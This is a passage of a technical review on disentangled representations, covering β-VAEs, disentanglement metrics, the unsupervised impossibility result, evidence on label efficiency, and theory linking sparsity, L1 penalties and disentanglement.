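# Disentangled representations and their links to generalisation and adversarial robustness

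## What disentanglement, generalisation and adversarial robustness mean

A disentangled representation is an internal code in which a machine-learning model keeps the separate causes of variation in its data, called factors of variation, apart from one another. For a set of computer-drawn teapots, one number in the code would hold the direction from which the pot is viewed, another the camera's height, and another the amount of red in the glaze. An ordinary neural network can mix this information, so that turning the teapot changes many of the network's internal numbers.

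In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) trace the idea of one feature per factor back at least to a 1992 paper by Schmidhuber. Such a code was appealing because it might help a system generalise beyond its training data. A system that already represented colour and shape separately might learn a new task from a handful of labels, or recognise a familiar shape in an unfamiliar colour. Later researchers hoped that these codes would also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model err.

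### Factors, codes and rotations

Suppose a generator g produces an image x = g(z) from K factors, z = (z₁, …, zₖ). The generator is a graphics program for synthetic data, and the physics of light, object and camera for photographs. An encoder f maps the image to a code, c = f(x), and a downstream predictor h maps the code to an answer, ŷ = h(f(x)), such as "cup" or "bottle". The training data include images and perhaps some labels y, but usually not z. Because only K quantities vary, the images lie on a surface of at most K dimensions, called the data manifold, inside the much larger space of all possible pixel values.

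The code is disentangled if it recovers z up to reordering the coordinates and separately rescaling each one, so that cⱼ = aⱼ·z_π(j), where π is a reordering and each aⱼ is a nonzero number. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) also gives a looser version for nonlinear models, in which any invertible function of a single factor may replace the multiplication by aⱼ. Such statements belong to the theory of identifiability, which covers when the data and stated assumptions determine the factors, and up to what ambiguity.

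Now take two factors, horizontal position z₁ and hue z₂, with the disentangled code c = (z₁, z₂), and rotate that code by 45 degrees:

c₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, c₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Moving the object now changes both coordinates, and so does repainting it. This code is entangled but has lost no information, and the position is exactly (c₁′ + c₂′)/√2. Distances between codes are also unchanged. A plain linear predictor can give the same answer as before on every image if its weights are rotated to match. If separated axes help at all here, it is because the procedure that fits h treats individual axes as special. A decision tree does this by splitting on one coordinate at a time, and a regression can do it by penalising the use of many coordinates.

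*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* instead defines disentanglement in terms of transformations of the world, such as moving an object or changing its colour. A code is disentangled if it splits into blocks, each of which changes under one group of transformations and stays fixed under the rest. Any axes can be used within a block, so a code may rotate the position coordinates but may not mix position with hue. Three-dimensional rotation has to stay in one block, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in the opposite order. The causal definition in *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) allows factors to be correlated in the data, provided that they do not cause one another. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) still found no widely accepted definition.

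### The variational autoencoder and the β-VAE

Most experiments in this field begin with the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Its encoder maps each image x to a distribution over codes instead of a single code. For every coordinate j, it outputs a mean μⱼ(x) and a spread σⱼ(x), and the model draws cⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ·(random noise). A decoder then approximately rebuilds the image from the noisy code. When a later task needs one fixed code per image, researchers usually take the mean, so f(x) = μ(x).

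Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data:

log p(x) ≥ E log p(x | c) − KL( q(c | x) ‖ p(c) ).

The first term on the right, averaged over codes from the encoder's cloud q(c | x), rewards faithful reconstruction. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the cloud for this image with a fixed prior p(c), a standard bell curve in every coordinate. With Gaussian clouds whose coordinates have independent noise, it has a closed form:

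KL = ½ Σⱼ ( μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ² ).

A coordinate with μⱼ = 0 and σⱼ = 1 for every image has zero KL penalty and carries no information about the images. Making the coordinate more precise by shrinking σⱼ to 0.1, with μⱼ still at 0, raises the penalty to about 1.8 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits).

The β-VAE, from Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, puts a weight on that price:

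objective = E log p(x | c) − β · KL( q(c | x) ‖ p(c) ).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit in a constrained problem, which is to reconstruct the data as well as possible while keeping the divergence below ε. The best β varies with the data. The same paper used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for synthetic faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities, and proposed choosing β with a few labels or by looking at the results.

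Higgins and colleagues gave two reasons why a heavier penalty should separate factors. First, a tight limit on information should force the model towards its most efficient description of the data, and if independent factors produced the data, a description in terms of those factors should be efficient. Second, the coordinates of the prior are independent, so keeping the code close to the prior should discourage dependence between the code's coordinates. They offered this explanation as a hypothesis and accepted that a code with less capacity loses fine detail and gives blurrier reconstructions.

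The second reason is incomplete. A standard bell curve in several dimensions is round, so rotating the code leaves the prior unchanged, and the prior cannot favour the true axes over mixed ones. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) suggested that the noise does favour the true axes. Some factors matter more to reconstruction than others. For example, placing a shape a few pixels off damages the image more than getting its size slightly wrong. The model therefore benefits from encoding some factors more precisely than others. Because the noise is independent across coordinates, the model can only set precision separately for each coordinate, which favours giving each factor its own coordinate.

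To test the idea, they gave a simplified model the true factors of a set of white shapes and raised its information budget step by step. Below about 5 nats, the whole budget was split equally between horizontal and vertical position. Scale entered at around 6 nats, and shape and rotation came later. The experiment supports the claim that factors differ in value, but it doesn't test whether a model can discover the axes, because this one was given the factors. The equal split is also a problem, because the argument doesn't explain why a model should keep two equally valuable factors apart rather than rotate one into the other.

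Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, reached a related conclusion by analysing the decoder. Independent noise pushes the decoder to be locally orthogonal, meaning that small steps along different code coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions of greatest variance, chooses its axes in much the same way. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) found that the encoding of a linear VAE closely matches that of PCA. So the β-VAE favours rotations that align the code's axes with directions of variance, which need not be the factors a person would name. Learning those factors from unlabelled data alone is impossible in general without assumptions about the model or the data.

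### Measuring disentanglement

Early work judged codes by eye: a researcher varied one coordinate, decoded the result and looked at what changed. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, replaced the inspection with three scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, together known as DCI. The method needs data with known factors. It trains a simple predictor, or probe, to recover each factor from the code, and records in a matrix R how much the probe relies on coordinate cᵢ to predict factor zⱼ. Scaled so that each column adds up to one, R might look like this:

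| | position z₁ | hue z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| c₂ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

To compute disentanglement (D), we scale each row to sum to one, calculate its entropy with logarithms to base K, the number of factors, and subtract that entropy from 1. The resulting score ranges from 0 for a coordinate used equally for all factors to 1 for a coordinate used for only one. D is the average of these scores, weighted by how much the probe relies on each coordinate, so unused coordinates hardly count. In the table, each row has an entropy of 0.47, so D = 0.53, a middling score for a code that looks fairly clean. For the code rotated by 45 degrees, every entry is 0.5, so D = 0.

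Completeness (C) applies the same calculation to the columns to measure how well a single coordinate captures each factor. If two coordinates shared the position equally and a third held the hue, D would be 1 but C only 0.68. Informativeness (I) is the accuracy of the probe's predictions, and the rotated code has a perfect I. A high I with a low D means that the information is present but mixed. Eastwood and colleagues proved that a code scaled to unit variance identifies the factors up to order and sign if D, C and I all equal 1, the code has as many coordinates as there are factors, and the probe is linear.

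All three DCI scores depend on the probe. On rendered teapots, Eastwood and Williams measured D = 0.67 for the VAE and 0.66 for a β-VAE with β = 6 using a sparse linear probe, but 0.86 and 0.90 using random forests, so the heavier penalty raised D with only one of the two probes. When the data depend on a linear mixture of factors with a rotationally symmetric distribution, I remains valid but D and C lose their meaning, because such data have no preferred axes. A code can also be easier to use because it is larger. Eastwood and colleagues added a score for ease of use, explicitness, which is high when a weak probe does nearly as well as a strong one. On an image set with seven factors, it rose from 0.71 for a plain autoencoder with seven coordinates to 0.93 for one with 500. Anyone comparing codes of different sizes can therefore mistake an effect of size for an effect of disentanglement.

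### Four claimed benefits

A representation could have any one of the claimed advantages of disentanglement without the others, although the literature often lists them together.

The claim about labels is that, once f is fixed, learning h takes fewer labelled examples if f is disentangled. Let n(f, ε) be the smallest number of labelled examples from which a given learning procedure reaches an expected error of at most ε. The claim is then that n(f, ε) < n(f′, ε), where f is disentangled and f′ holds the same information in mixed form. The usual reason given is that a task depends on few factors. For example, a predictor that needs only shape can ignore the coordinates for size and colour, provided that the learning procedure can identify which ones to ignore.

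Generalising to new combinations depends on which factor values occurred together in training. Five factors with ten values each have 50 values between them but 100,000 combinations, and no realistic dataset covers them all. Let S be the training support, the set of combinations that occur in training, and suppose each individual value appears somewhere in S. Compositional generalisation means that the error on combinations outside S stays close to the error on those inside it. Tonnaer gives the example of a model that has seen red arrows in many orientations and yellow arrows in only one, and then meets a yellow arrow pointing down. To generalise, f must encode the unfamiliar image correctly, and h must then handle a region of the code where it had no training examples.

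A domain is a way of producing data, such as a simulator or a real camera. A predictor succeeds under domain shift if, without further training, it makes few more errors in a target domain than in the source domain where it was fitted, so that err(target) − err(source) is small. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) formalises this for agents that learn by reward, with both domains sharing the same factors but differing in how often each combination occurs. For example, oranges appear in blue rooms and apples in red rooms during training, and the reverse at test. An agent that has learnt "orange in a blue room" as one unit fails, whereas an agent with separate coordinates for fruit and room can disregard the room. Under this definition, the third claim largely repeats the second. Moving from simulated to real images is harder because the generator changes from g to some g′, and an encoder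 that recovers z from g(z) may not recover it from g′(z).

Adversarial robustness involves an opponent. Write δ for a change to the pixels and ρ for the largest size allowed. Robust accuracy is then

the share of pairs (x, y) for which h(f(x + δ)) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

No experiment can try every δ, so researchers report accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, which is at least as high as accuracy under the worst possible δ. An autoencoder has no class label to corrupt, so attacks target its reconstruction instead. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) describes attacks that slightly distort the input to make the reconstruction resemble a different image chosen by the attacker.

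Of the four claims, this one follows least directly from the definition. Disentanglement constrains f on images that the generator can produce, but x + δ will typically lie off the data manifold, where the definition does not constrain f. The damage there is limited by the Lipschitz constants of f and h, which measure how far each function can stretch small distances. Rotating the code does not change the Lipschitz constant of f.

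### The original hypothesis

Early papers argued for these benefits cautiously. In their review *Representation Learning* (2012; journal version 2013), Bengio, Courville and Vincent hypothesised that a learning algorithm's success depends partly on how far the representation entangles the factors behind the data. They argued that what a model learns about one factor mostly holds across many settings of the others, and that different tasks draw on overlapping sets of factors. Since nobody knows in advance which factors a future task will need, they recommended separating as many as possible and discarding little. They cited transfer-learning competitions that representation-learning methods had won, but those wins did not show how much disentanglement contributed. They also expected separating the factors to make a representation more robust to natural variation, such as the interplay of lights,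 shadows and materials, which is a different property from resistance to an attacker.

The β-VAE paper of 2017 repeated the expected benefits of disentangled representations as suggestions from earlier authors, and its own experiments mainly measured how well the model separated factors. *DARLA*, published the same year, reported that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet validated the usefulness of these representations empirically, and set out to do so for transfer between domains. In 2018, Burgess and colleagues cited *DARLA* as having shown a benefit, but *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, from the same laboratory and year, still described gains in data efficiency as something the approach "posits". In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe the record since then as mixed, with some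 studies reporting clear savings in data and better behaviour outside the training distribution, and others finding no significant advantage or even harm.

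## Tests of whether disentangled representations need fewer labelled examples

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) tested more than 12,000 trained models and found that disentanglement did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed. They also proved that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the factors, which matters for the experiment because researchers need a way to obtain disentangled representations before they can test them.

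### Why unlabelled images cannot fix the axes

Suppose horizontal position z₁ and hue z₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Applying the earlier 45-degree rotation to these factors instead of the code gives z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Each new variable has mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the rotated pair has the same distribution as the original pair.

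Suppose a generator g turns (z₁, z₂) into images, and a second generator, g′, first undoes the rotation and then applies g. If both receive independent standard Gaussians as input, they produce the same distribution of images. The factors are position and hue for g, but "position plus hue" and "position minus hue" for g′. We therefore can't tell which generator made a set of unlabelled images, however large the set is, and a code that is disentangled for one generator is completely mixed for the other.

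The theorem extends this to any number of independent factors above one, provided that their distribution has a density. Infinitely many invertible maps then leave the distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. For example, if two factors are uniform on a square, we can convert each coordinate to a Gaussian using cumulative distribution functions, rotate, and convert back. This mixes the coordinates but leaves the distribution uniform on the square. Locatello and colleagues noted that Hyvärinen and Pajunen had obtained similar results in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis, the problem of recovering independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture. They presented their explicit construction of a fully entangled alternative as the main novelty.

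The theorem covers arbitrary generators, but real ones may have structure that a learner can exploit. To do so, the learner needs an inductive bias towards some codes over others, and that bias must pick out the true factors in the data it is given.

### The search for a saving in labels

The experiment used the β-VAE and five related methods on seven image sets, each at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds per strength. That makes 12,600 models, all with the same architecture and a ten-coordinate code. The images showed simple shapes, cars and toys, and in one set the shapes lay on patches of Munch's *The Scream*.

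For each frozen code, Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors, using either logistic regression or gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together). They measured sample efficiency as

average accuracy with 100 labels / average accuracy with 10,000 labels.

A code gets an efficiency score of 1 if it already reaches its full accuracy with 100 labels. Codes with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. Accuracy rose with most disentanglement scores on the dSprites images (flat shapes that vary in position, size and rotation) and to some degree on Shapes3D (coloured objects in a simple room), but the relation was weak or absent elsewhere. Even on these two datasets the cause was unclear, since some disentanglement scores may partly reflect how much information a code contains.

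The ratio is an imperfect measure of labels saved. A code whose accuracy rises from 30% with 100 labels to a final 33% scores 0.91, while one that rises from 60% to 90% scores 0.67, despite being twice as accurate with 100 labels. The null result is therefore evidence against the claim that disentangled codes approach their final accuracy with fewer labels, but it is weaker evidence about which code a person with 100 labels should choose.

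Disentanglement also depended heavily on the random seed. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Choosing settings on one image set and applying them to another did at least as well as a random choice in only 59.3% of trials, even when the disentanglement metric stayed the same. Using the metrics to find a disentangled model also requires labels, because they need known factors, often for many images. Any estimate of how many labels disentanglement saves has to take these into account.

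*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, concludes more cautiously that greater disentanglement does not seem to "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

### Visual puzzles

In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) tried a harder task and got a different result. They built puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the bottom-right image missing, which the solver must pick from six candidates. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row. For example, every object in the top row might be red and every object in the middle row blue. The solver must work out from the two complete rows which factors stay constant, then find the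 candidate that keeps them constant in the third. The wrong candidates are versions of the right answer altered to break the rule.

The 360 encoders came from the same six methods, again with six penalty strengths each, but with five seeds and two image sets. The researchers trained ten solvers on each frozen encoder, 3,600 in all. Each solver was a Wild Relation Network (WReN), which passes every pair of image codes through one small network and converts the sum of the outputs into a score for the candidate answer. Average accuracy reached about 80% on puzzles made from a modified dSprites and 90% on puzzles made from 3dshapes (the same images as Shapes3D), compared with about 17% for guessing.

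During the first 20,000 training steps, solvers that used more disentangled codes were more accurate on both image sets. This relation was strongest when disentanglement was measured by the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which test how a code behaves when one factor stays fixed and the others vary, a test close to what the puzzle requires. It was weak for MIG and SAP, which are higher when each factor is concentrated in a single coordinate. By 100,000 steps the advantage had largely disappeared, and the encoder's reconstruction error predicted accuracy better than any disentanglement score did.

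van Steenkiste and colleagues presented the effect as rank correlations and accuracy curves, not as a number of labels saved. A later rerun of the 3dshapes experiment by Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, gives an idea of its size. The rank correlation between FactorVAE score and solver accuracy was 0.56 after 1,000 steps, 0.65 after 2,000 and 0.57 after 10,000, where 1 would mean that the two put the encoders in exactly the same order. This is a substantial relation, though it concerns the order of the encoders and not the distance between them.

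"Few examples" also has an unusual meaning here, because the solver saw 32 new puzzles at every step. It had therefore seen 32,000 labelled puzzles after 1,000 steps and 640,000 after 20,000. Locatello and colleagues had looked for a benefit with 100 labels. The puzzle result supports faster learning on a difficult task, but it doesn't show that a handful of labels is enough, as was originally hoped.

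### Information as a rival explanation

A disentangled code might help because it separates the factors, or because encoders that separate factors well also happen to preserve them well. Van Steenkiste and colleagues had raised a version of this concern. To examine it, Nai and colleagues used 360 disentangling VAEs and 360 encoders trained with BYOL, a method that makes the codes of two altered copies of the same image agree and has no term that encourages separate factors. They trained five WReNs and five Transformers on each encoder, for a total of 7,200 solvers. Each solver was trained for 10,000 steps, within the period where the earlier study had found a benefit.

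The table shows the best average accuracy for each combination, with the disentanglement of the winning encoder as measured by a score called MED.

| Images | Solver | VAE accuracy | BYOL accuracy | VAE MED | BYOL MED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3dshapes | WReN | 84.8% | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 3dshapes | Transformer | 87.0% | 88.0% | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| dSprites, modified | WReN | 68.7% | 72.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |
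| dSprites, modified | Transformer | 66.4% | 78.1% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

BYOL did better every time, with much less disentangled codes. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between solvers trained on the same encoder, which had a standard deviation of up to 7 points. On 3dshapes, the best encoders from the two families also learned at similar speeds. Nai and colleagues used MED because it allows comparisons between codes of different sizes. A difference in size could itself have helped BYOL, given what Eastwood and colleagues found about larger codes. Still, solving these puzzles did not require a strongly disentangled code.

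To find what did predict success, Nai and colleagues measured informativeness with a logistic-regression probe. For the VAEs with WReN solvers on 3dshapes, the rank correlation between informativeness and puzzle accuracy was 0.57 after 1,000 steps, almost the same as for the FactorVAE score. After 5,000 steps it was 0.91, against 0.62 for the FactorVAE score. Among the BYOL encoders, informativeness remained a good predictor, while the FactorVAE score correlated negatively with accuracy. Informativeness also explains why the metrics had disagreed, since it correlated at 0.65 with the FactorVAE score but at only 0.06 with MIG.

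To separate disentanglement from probe accuracy, the researchers compared each VAE code with the five codes closest to it in probe accuracy and tested whether the more disentangled codes gave better solvers. After 1,000 training steps, these codes still had a small advantage, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.28 depending on the metric. By 10,000 steps, the correlations were between about −0.10 and 0.10.

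This is good evidence against the stronger reading of the 2019 result, but a linear probe measures "informativeness" only partially. It measures the information that a linear map can extract from a code, so it depends on how the code arranges that information. If training a VAE to separate factors also makes them linearly readable, then matching codes on probe accuracy removes part of a real benefit. The matching does isolate the value of having each factor on its own axis. We would expect that value to be small here, because a neural solver can learn to undo a rotation in its first layer.

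Large pretrained models give some support to this distinction between separate axes and separate information. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied vision transformers fine-tuned to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. Models pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 reached at least 97% accuracy on held-out images, and their early layers held shape and colour in separate linear subspaces. The researchers could transfer colour information from one image to another without affecting the shape information. They had to learn a rotation to find these subspaces, so the factors were separate but did not each have their own coordinate. In models that failed, a defect in either the object representations or the later comparison could prevent a general solution. Separating factors into blocks may therefore help with comparisons even if the choice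 of axes within the network matters little.

### Were the models disentangled enough?

One objection to the negative result of 2018 is that the codes tested were not properly disentangled. Locatello and colleagues acknowledged that their models did not reliably disentangle and that supervised or semi-supervised ones might behave differently. They also found that as the penalty grew, the coordinates of the noisy, sampled codes, which the methods optimise, generally became less correlated, while those of the mean codes, which the classifiers use, became more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlation between the means.

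The objection does limit what the negative result shows, because a weak relation among imperfectly disentangled representations doesn't establish how a perfectly disentangled one would perform. But the objection doesn't explain why the 2018 and 2019 studies disagreed, since both used the same six methods. They more likely disagreed because of differences in the task, the solver or the measure of efficiency.

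Van Steenkiste and colleagues came closer to the ideal case with a baseline that gave solvers the true factors. These solvers performed well after only a few steps of training. But the true factors are also complete and free of noise, unlike learned codes. A fair control would have been a rotated copy of the true factors, which keeps the same information but mixes the factors on each axis. Their baselines did not include one.

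*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) tested better-disentangled learned codes by repeating the puzzle experiment on Shapes3D with encoders trained on pairs of images that shared some factors. It reports better sample efficiency, again only at small sample sizes. The evidence is indirect, because the predictor of puzzle accuracy was the encoder's reconstruction loss on the pairs. That loss can be low because the factors are well separated, or just as easily because the code has kept more information, which is the explanation Nai and colleagues proposed in 2024.

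### Assumptions that make the factors identifiable

The impossibility theorem applies to arbitrary generators, so one way around it is to restrict the generator. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the image. In the simplest case, each factor controls its own set of pixels. A weaker condition, with some further requirements, allows the sets to overlap as long as neither contains the other. These results hold even if the factors are correlated in the data.

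*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires small changes in different factors to move the image in perpendicular directions, the property that Rolínek and colleagues had found the VAE's noise to encourage. Together with a technical condition on how those directions vary, this requirement identifies independent factors if at most one of them is Gaussian, and dependent factors if every combination of values can occur. The paper describes the result as a challenge to the impossibility claim, but the requirement is better read as one of the extra assumptions that the theorem makes necessary. The result still does not cover the 45-degree example, where both independent factors are Gaussian.

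Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) address that pair in *DSReg*. They start from a code that is correct up to a rotation and choose the rotation that gives the sparsest dependence between code and observations. If position affects one set of observed variables and colour another, each rotated coordinate affects both sets, so the mixing can be detected. The method identifies the factors if no two of them affect exactly the same observed variables and their effects do not cancel. The first condition can fail in simple cases, such as a plain disc on a plain background, where position and hue both affect every pixel that the disc covers in any of the dataset's images.

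DSReg only rotates an existing code, so it changes the axes without changing the information. The earlier comparisons between encoders could not separate the two. Zheng and colleagues report that the rotation preserved predictions that use the whole code and made individual factors easier to predict from a few labels. If so, the choice of axes can reduce the number of labels needed, at least when a task depends on only a small part of the code.

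## Sparse tasks: a theorem on when disentanglement saves data

The rotated code showed that separate axes can help only a learning procedure that treats individual axes as special. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) worked out which procedures can benefit, and by how much, in feature selection, where a few useful inputs must be found among many useless ones. The same mathematics applies when a task needs only a few factors of a disentangled code.

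### Learners that ignore the axes

Let S be a set of labelled codes, and let MS be the same set after we apply a rotation M to every code. Write A[S](c) for the prediction that a learning procedure A gives for a new code c after training on S. The procedure is rotationally invariant if

A[S](c) = A[MS](Mc)

for every S, M and c. A disentangled code and its rotated copy then lead to the same predictions, and so to the same errors and the same need for labels. In the earlier notation, n(f, ε) = n(f′, ε), and disentanglement saves nothing.

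Logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, has this property. Rotating the weights along with the code doesn't change the score w·c, or the penalty, which depends only on the length of w. So if w are the best weights for the original data, the rotated weights Mw are the best for the rotated data, and the predictions are the same.

This argument fails for an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights. The weights (1, 0) have an absolute sum of 1, but a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and raises the sum to 1.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours predictors that lie along the axes, and in practice it sets many weights to exactly zero.

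Ng lists other rotationally invariant procedures, including the perceptron, support vector machines with most kernels, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from random weights with no preferred direction. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, break this invariance. Naive Bayes and ordinary decision trees are not invariant. The invariance of neural networks may partly explain why the neural solvers in the visual puzzles gained so little from separate axes in the long run.

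### Three factors out of 1,000

Suppose a code holds 1,000 factors and a task depends on three of them, with the answer "yes" if z₁ + z₂ + z₃ exceeds a threshold. The weights are w = (1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0). If we apply a random rotation M to the code, the correct weights become Mw. Rotation preserves length, so the squares of the new weights still sum to 3, but are now spread over 1,000 coordinates. A typical weight has magnitude about √(3/1000) ≈ 0.055, and almost certainly none is exactly zero. The sum of the absolute weights rises from 3 to about 44.

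Suppose a learner is given the threshold and the fact that three of 1,000 factors matter equally. In the disentangled code, it only has to identify those three from about 166 million possible sets. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so no method can guarantee the right choice with fewer than 28 labels. With a million factors, the minimum is only 58. Real methods need several times more, but the number grows with the logarithm of the number of factors. In the rotated code, a learner that isn't given M has 1,000 weights to fit, and the number of labels it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Going from 1,000 factors to a million would then take about 1,000 times as many labels.

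Ng proved that, with K inputs, logistic regression with an L1 penalty needs at most log K examples times a polynomial in the number of relevant inputs, the size of their weights and the accuracy required. Ng also proved that for any rotationally invariant procedure, there is a problem with a single relevant input on which the procedure needs at least on the order of K/ε examples to reach an error of ε.

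The proof of the lower bound starts from a standard result in learning theory, that some linear classification problem in K dimensions requires about K/ε examples. It then rotates that problem so that the weight vector points along the first axis. The label now depends on only one input, so a method that selects features well should learn it easily. But a rotationally invariant procedure performs exactly as well as before, so it still needs about K/ε examples.

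The L1 penalty does not solve the problem once the code is mixed. In Ng's upper bound, the richness of the set of predictors the learner must consider grows with log K times the square of the sum of the weights' absolute values. Raising that sum from 3 to 44 therefore multiplies the richness by more than 200.

He also ran simulations close to this example, with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 normally distributed inputs. When only one input was relevant, the error with an L2 penalty climbed quickly towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing, while the error with an L1 penalty stayed very low even at 1,000 inputs. L1 also did clearly better with three relevant inputs, and when each input had half the weight of the one before.

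The lower bound describes a worst case, and some data are easier to learn from. Ng classifies any procedure that first applies independent component analysis (ICA) as rotationally invariant. If the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, ICA may find the right axes without any labels, and a sparse predictor can then use them. Such a procedure could learn quickly, but it would learn just as quickly from the rotated code, so a disentangled code would give it no advantage. The difference between K and log K also matters little when K is small, and the codes that Locatello and colleagues tested in 2018 had only ten coordinates.

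### The argument for learned representations

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) extended this reasoning from rotations to any invertible linear mixing in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. They write the true factors as z = Bc, where c is the learned code and B is an invertible matrix. The code is disentangled if B only reorders and rescales its entries, and linearly entangled otherwise. The assumption that learned codes differ from the factors only by such a matrix is less restrictive than it looks, because earlier work had shown that several common methods, including contrastive learning and language modelling, determine their representations up to a linear map.

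Each task's label depends on the factors through a weight matrix W with only ℓ non-zero columns, so the task uses ℓ factors. Without a penalty, maximum-likelihood fitting gives the same predictions whatever B is. With unlimited data, the best weights on the code are WB.

Limiting the predictor to ℓ coordinates reduces the estimation error, which comes from fitting a finite sample, because there are fewer predictors to choose between. This holds for every code, but codes differ in approximation error, the error that would remain even with unlimited data. If the code is disentangled, WB has as many non-zero columns as W, so the best predictor is still allowed, whereas an entangled code can give WB far more non-zero columns, and the limit then excludes the best predictor. We should therefore expect disentanglement to help when tasks are sparse, labels are scarce and the learner exploits sparsity.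 The argument doesn't quantify how many labels are saved, but Ng's theorems give an idea of the rates.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing the true factors with a rotated copy of them, a control missing from the visual puzzle experiments. They drew 100 correlated Gaussian factors, made each label a noisy weighted sum of some of them, and fitted linear regressions with either an L1 penalty (the lasso) or an L2 penalty (ridge regression). When the labels depended on five factors, the lasso reached an R² above 0.5 from 25 examples of the true factors, where an R² of 1 means perfect prediction. R² stayed near zero for the lasso on the rotated factors and for ridge regression on either version. The lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples of the true factors, but needed 150 of the rotated ones.

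Ridge regression performed identically on the two codes. With few examples, the lasso on the rotated code did worst, so assuming sparsity along the wrong axes can hurt performance. The benefit shrank as the share of relevant factors rose from 5% to 80%. Because the two codes held the same information, the result is clean evidence that the choice of axes can reduce the number of labels needed, here by a factor of three. However, the experiment is an ideal case because it uses true factors instead of learned ones, and the labels depend on them linearly.

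### Recovering the factors from many sparse tasks

Sparse predictors can also help to find the factors. Lachapelle and colleagues considered one encoder shared by many tasks, with a separate linear predictor, or head, for each task. Each head fits its task as well as it can while using no more coordinates than the task has relevant factors. They proved that, if the data and tasks are varied enough, any encoder that minimises the average error under this restriction must be disentangled. The impossibility result for unlabelled images does not apply here because the tasks supply labels. The theorem also allows the factors to be correlated.

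Three assumptions ensure that the code is correct up to an invertible matrix B: the factors must vary in every direction, the task weights must do the same, and the distribution of labels must determine Wz. Two further assumptions determine the axes. For every pair of factors i and j, some task must use i without j, and among tasks that use the same set of factors, the weights must vary enough that any fixed combination of them has zero probability of cancelling out.

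The proof then works by counting coordinates. Each factor is a weighted sum of code coordinates. Since B is invertible, we can assign each factor a different coordinate from its own sum, which we call its partner. Take a task that uses a set S of factors. Its head must use the partner of every factor in S, because cancellation has zero probability. These partners already reach the limit on how many coordinates the head can use, so it can't use any others. Now suppose the partner of factor j also appeared in the sum for another factor i. Some task uses i but not j, and its head would also need the partner of j, which would exceed the limit. So each coordinate appears in only one factor's sum, and the code is disentangled.

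Cancellation can defeat the method when the tasks are too regular. The paper gives an example with three factors and three tasks, z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃ and z₂ + z₃. Suppose the factors depend on the learned code as follows:

z₁ = 3c₁ − c₂ − c₃
z₂ = −c₁ + c₂ + 3c₃
z₃ = c₁ + 3c₂ + c₃

The first task becomes 2c₁ + 2c₃, because c₂ cancels, and the others become 4c₁ + 2c₂ and 4c₂ + 4c₃. Every task needs two coordinates of this thoroughly mixed code, just as it needs two of the true factors, so sparsity cannot distinguish the codes. If we change the first task to z₁ + 1.1z₂, c₂ returns with a weight of 0.1, and the task needs three coordinates of the mixed code but still only two true factors.

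The condition on pairs determines how many tasks we need. If each task includes each factor independently with probability p, then the chance that T tasks fail to separate some pair is at most

K(K − 1) · (1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ.

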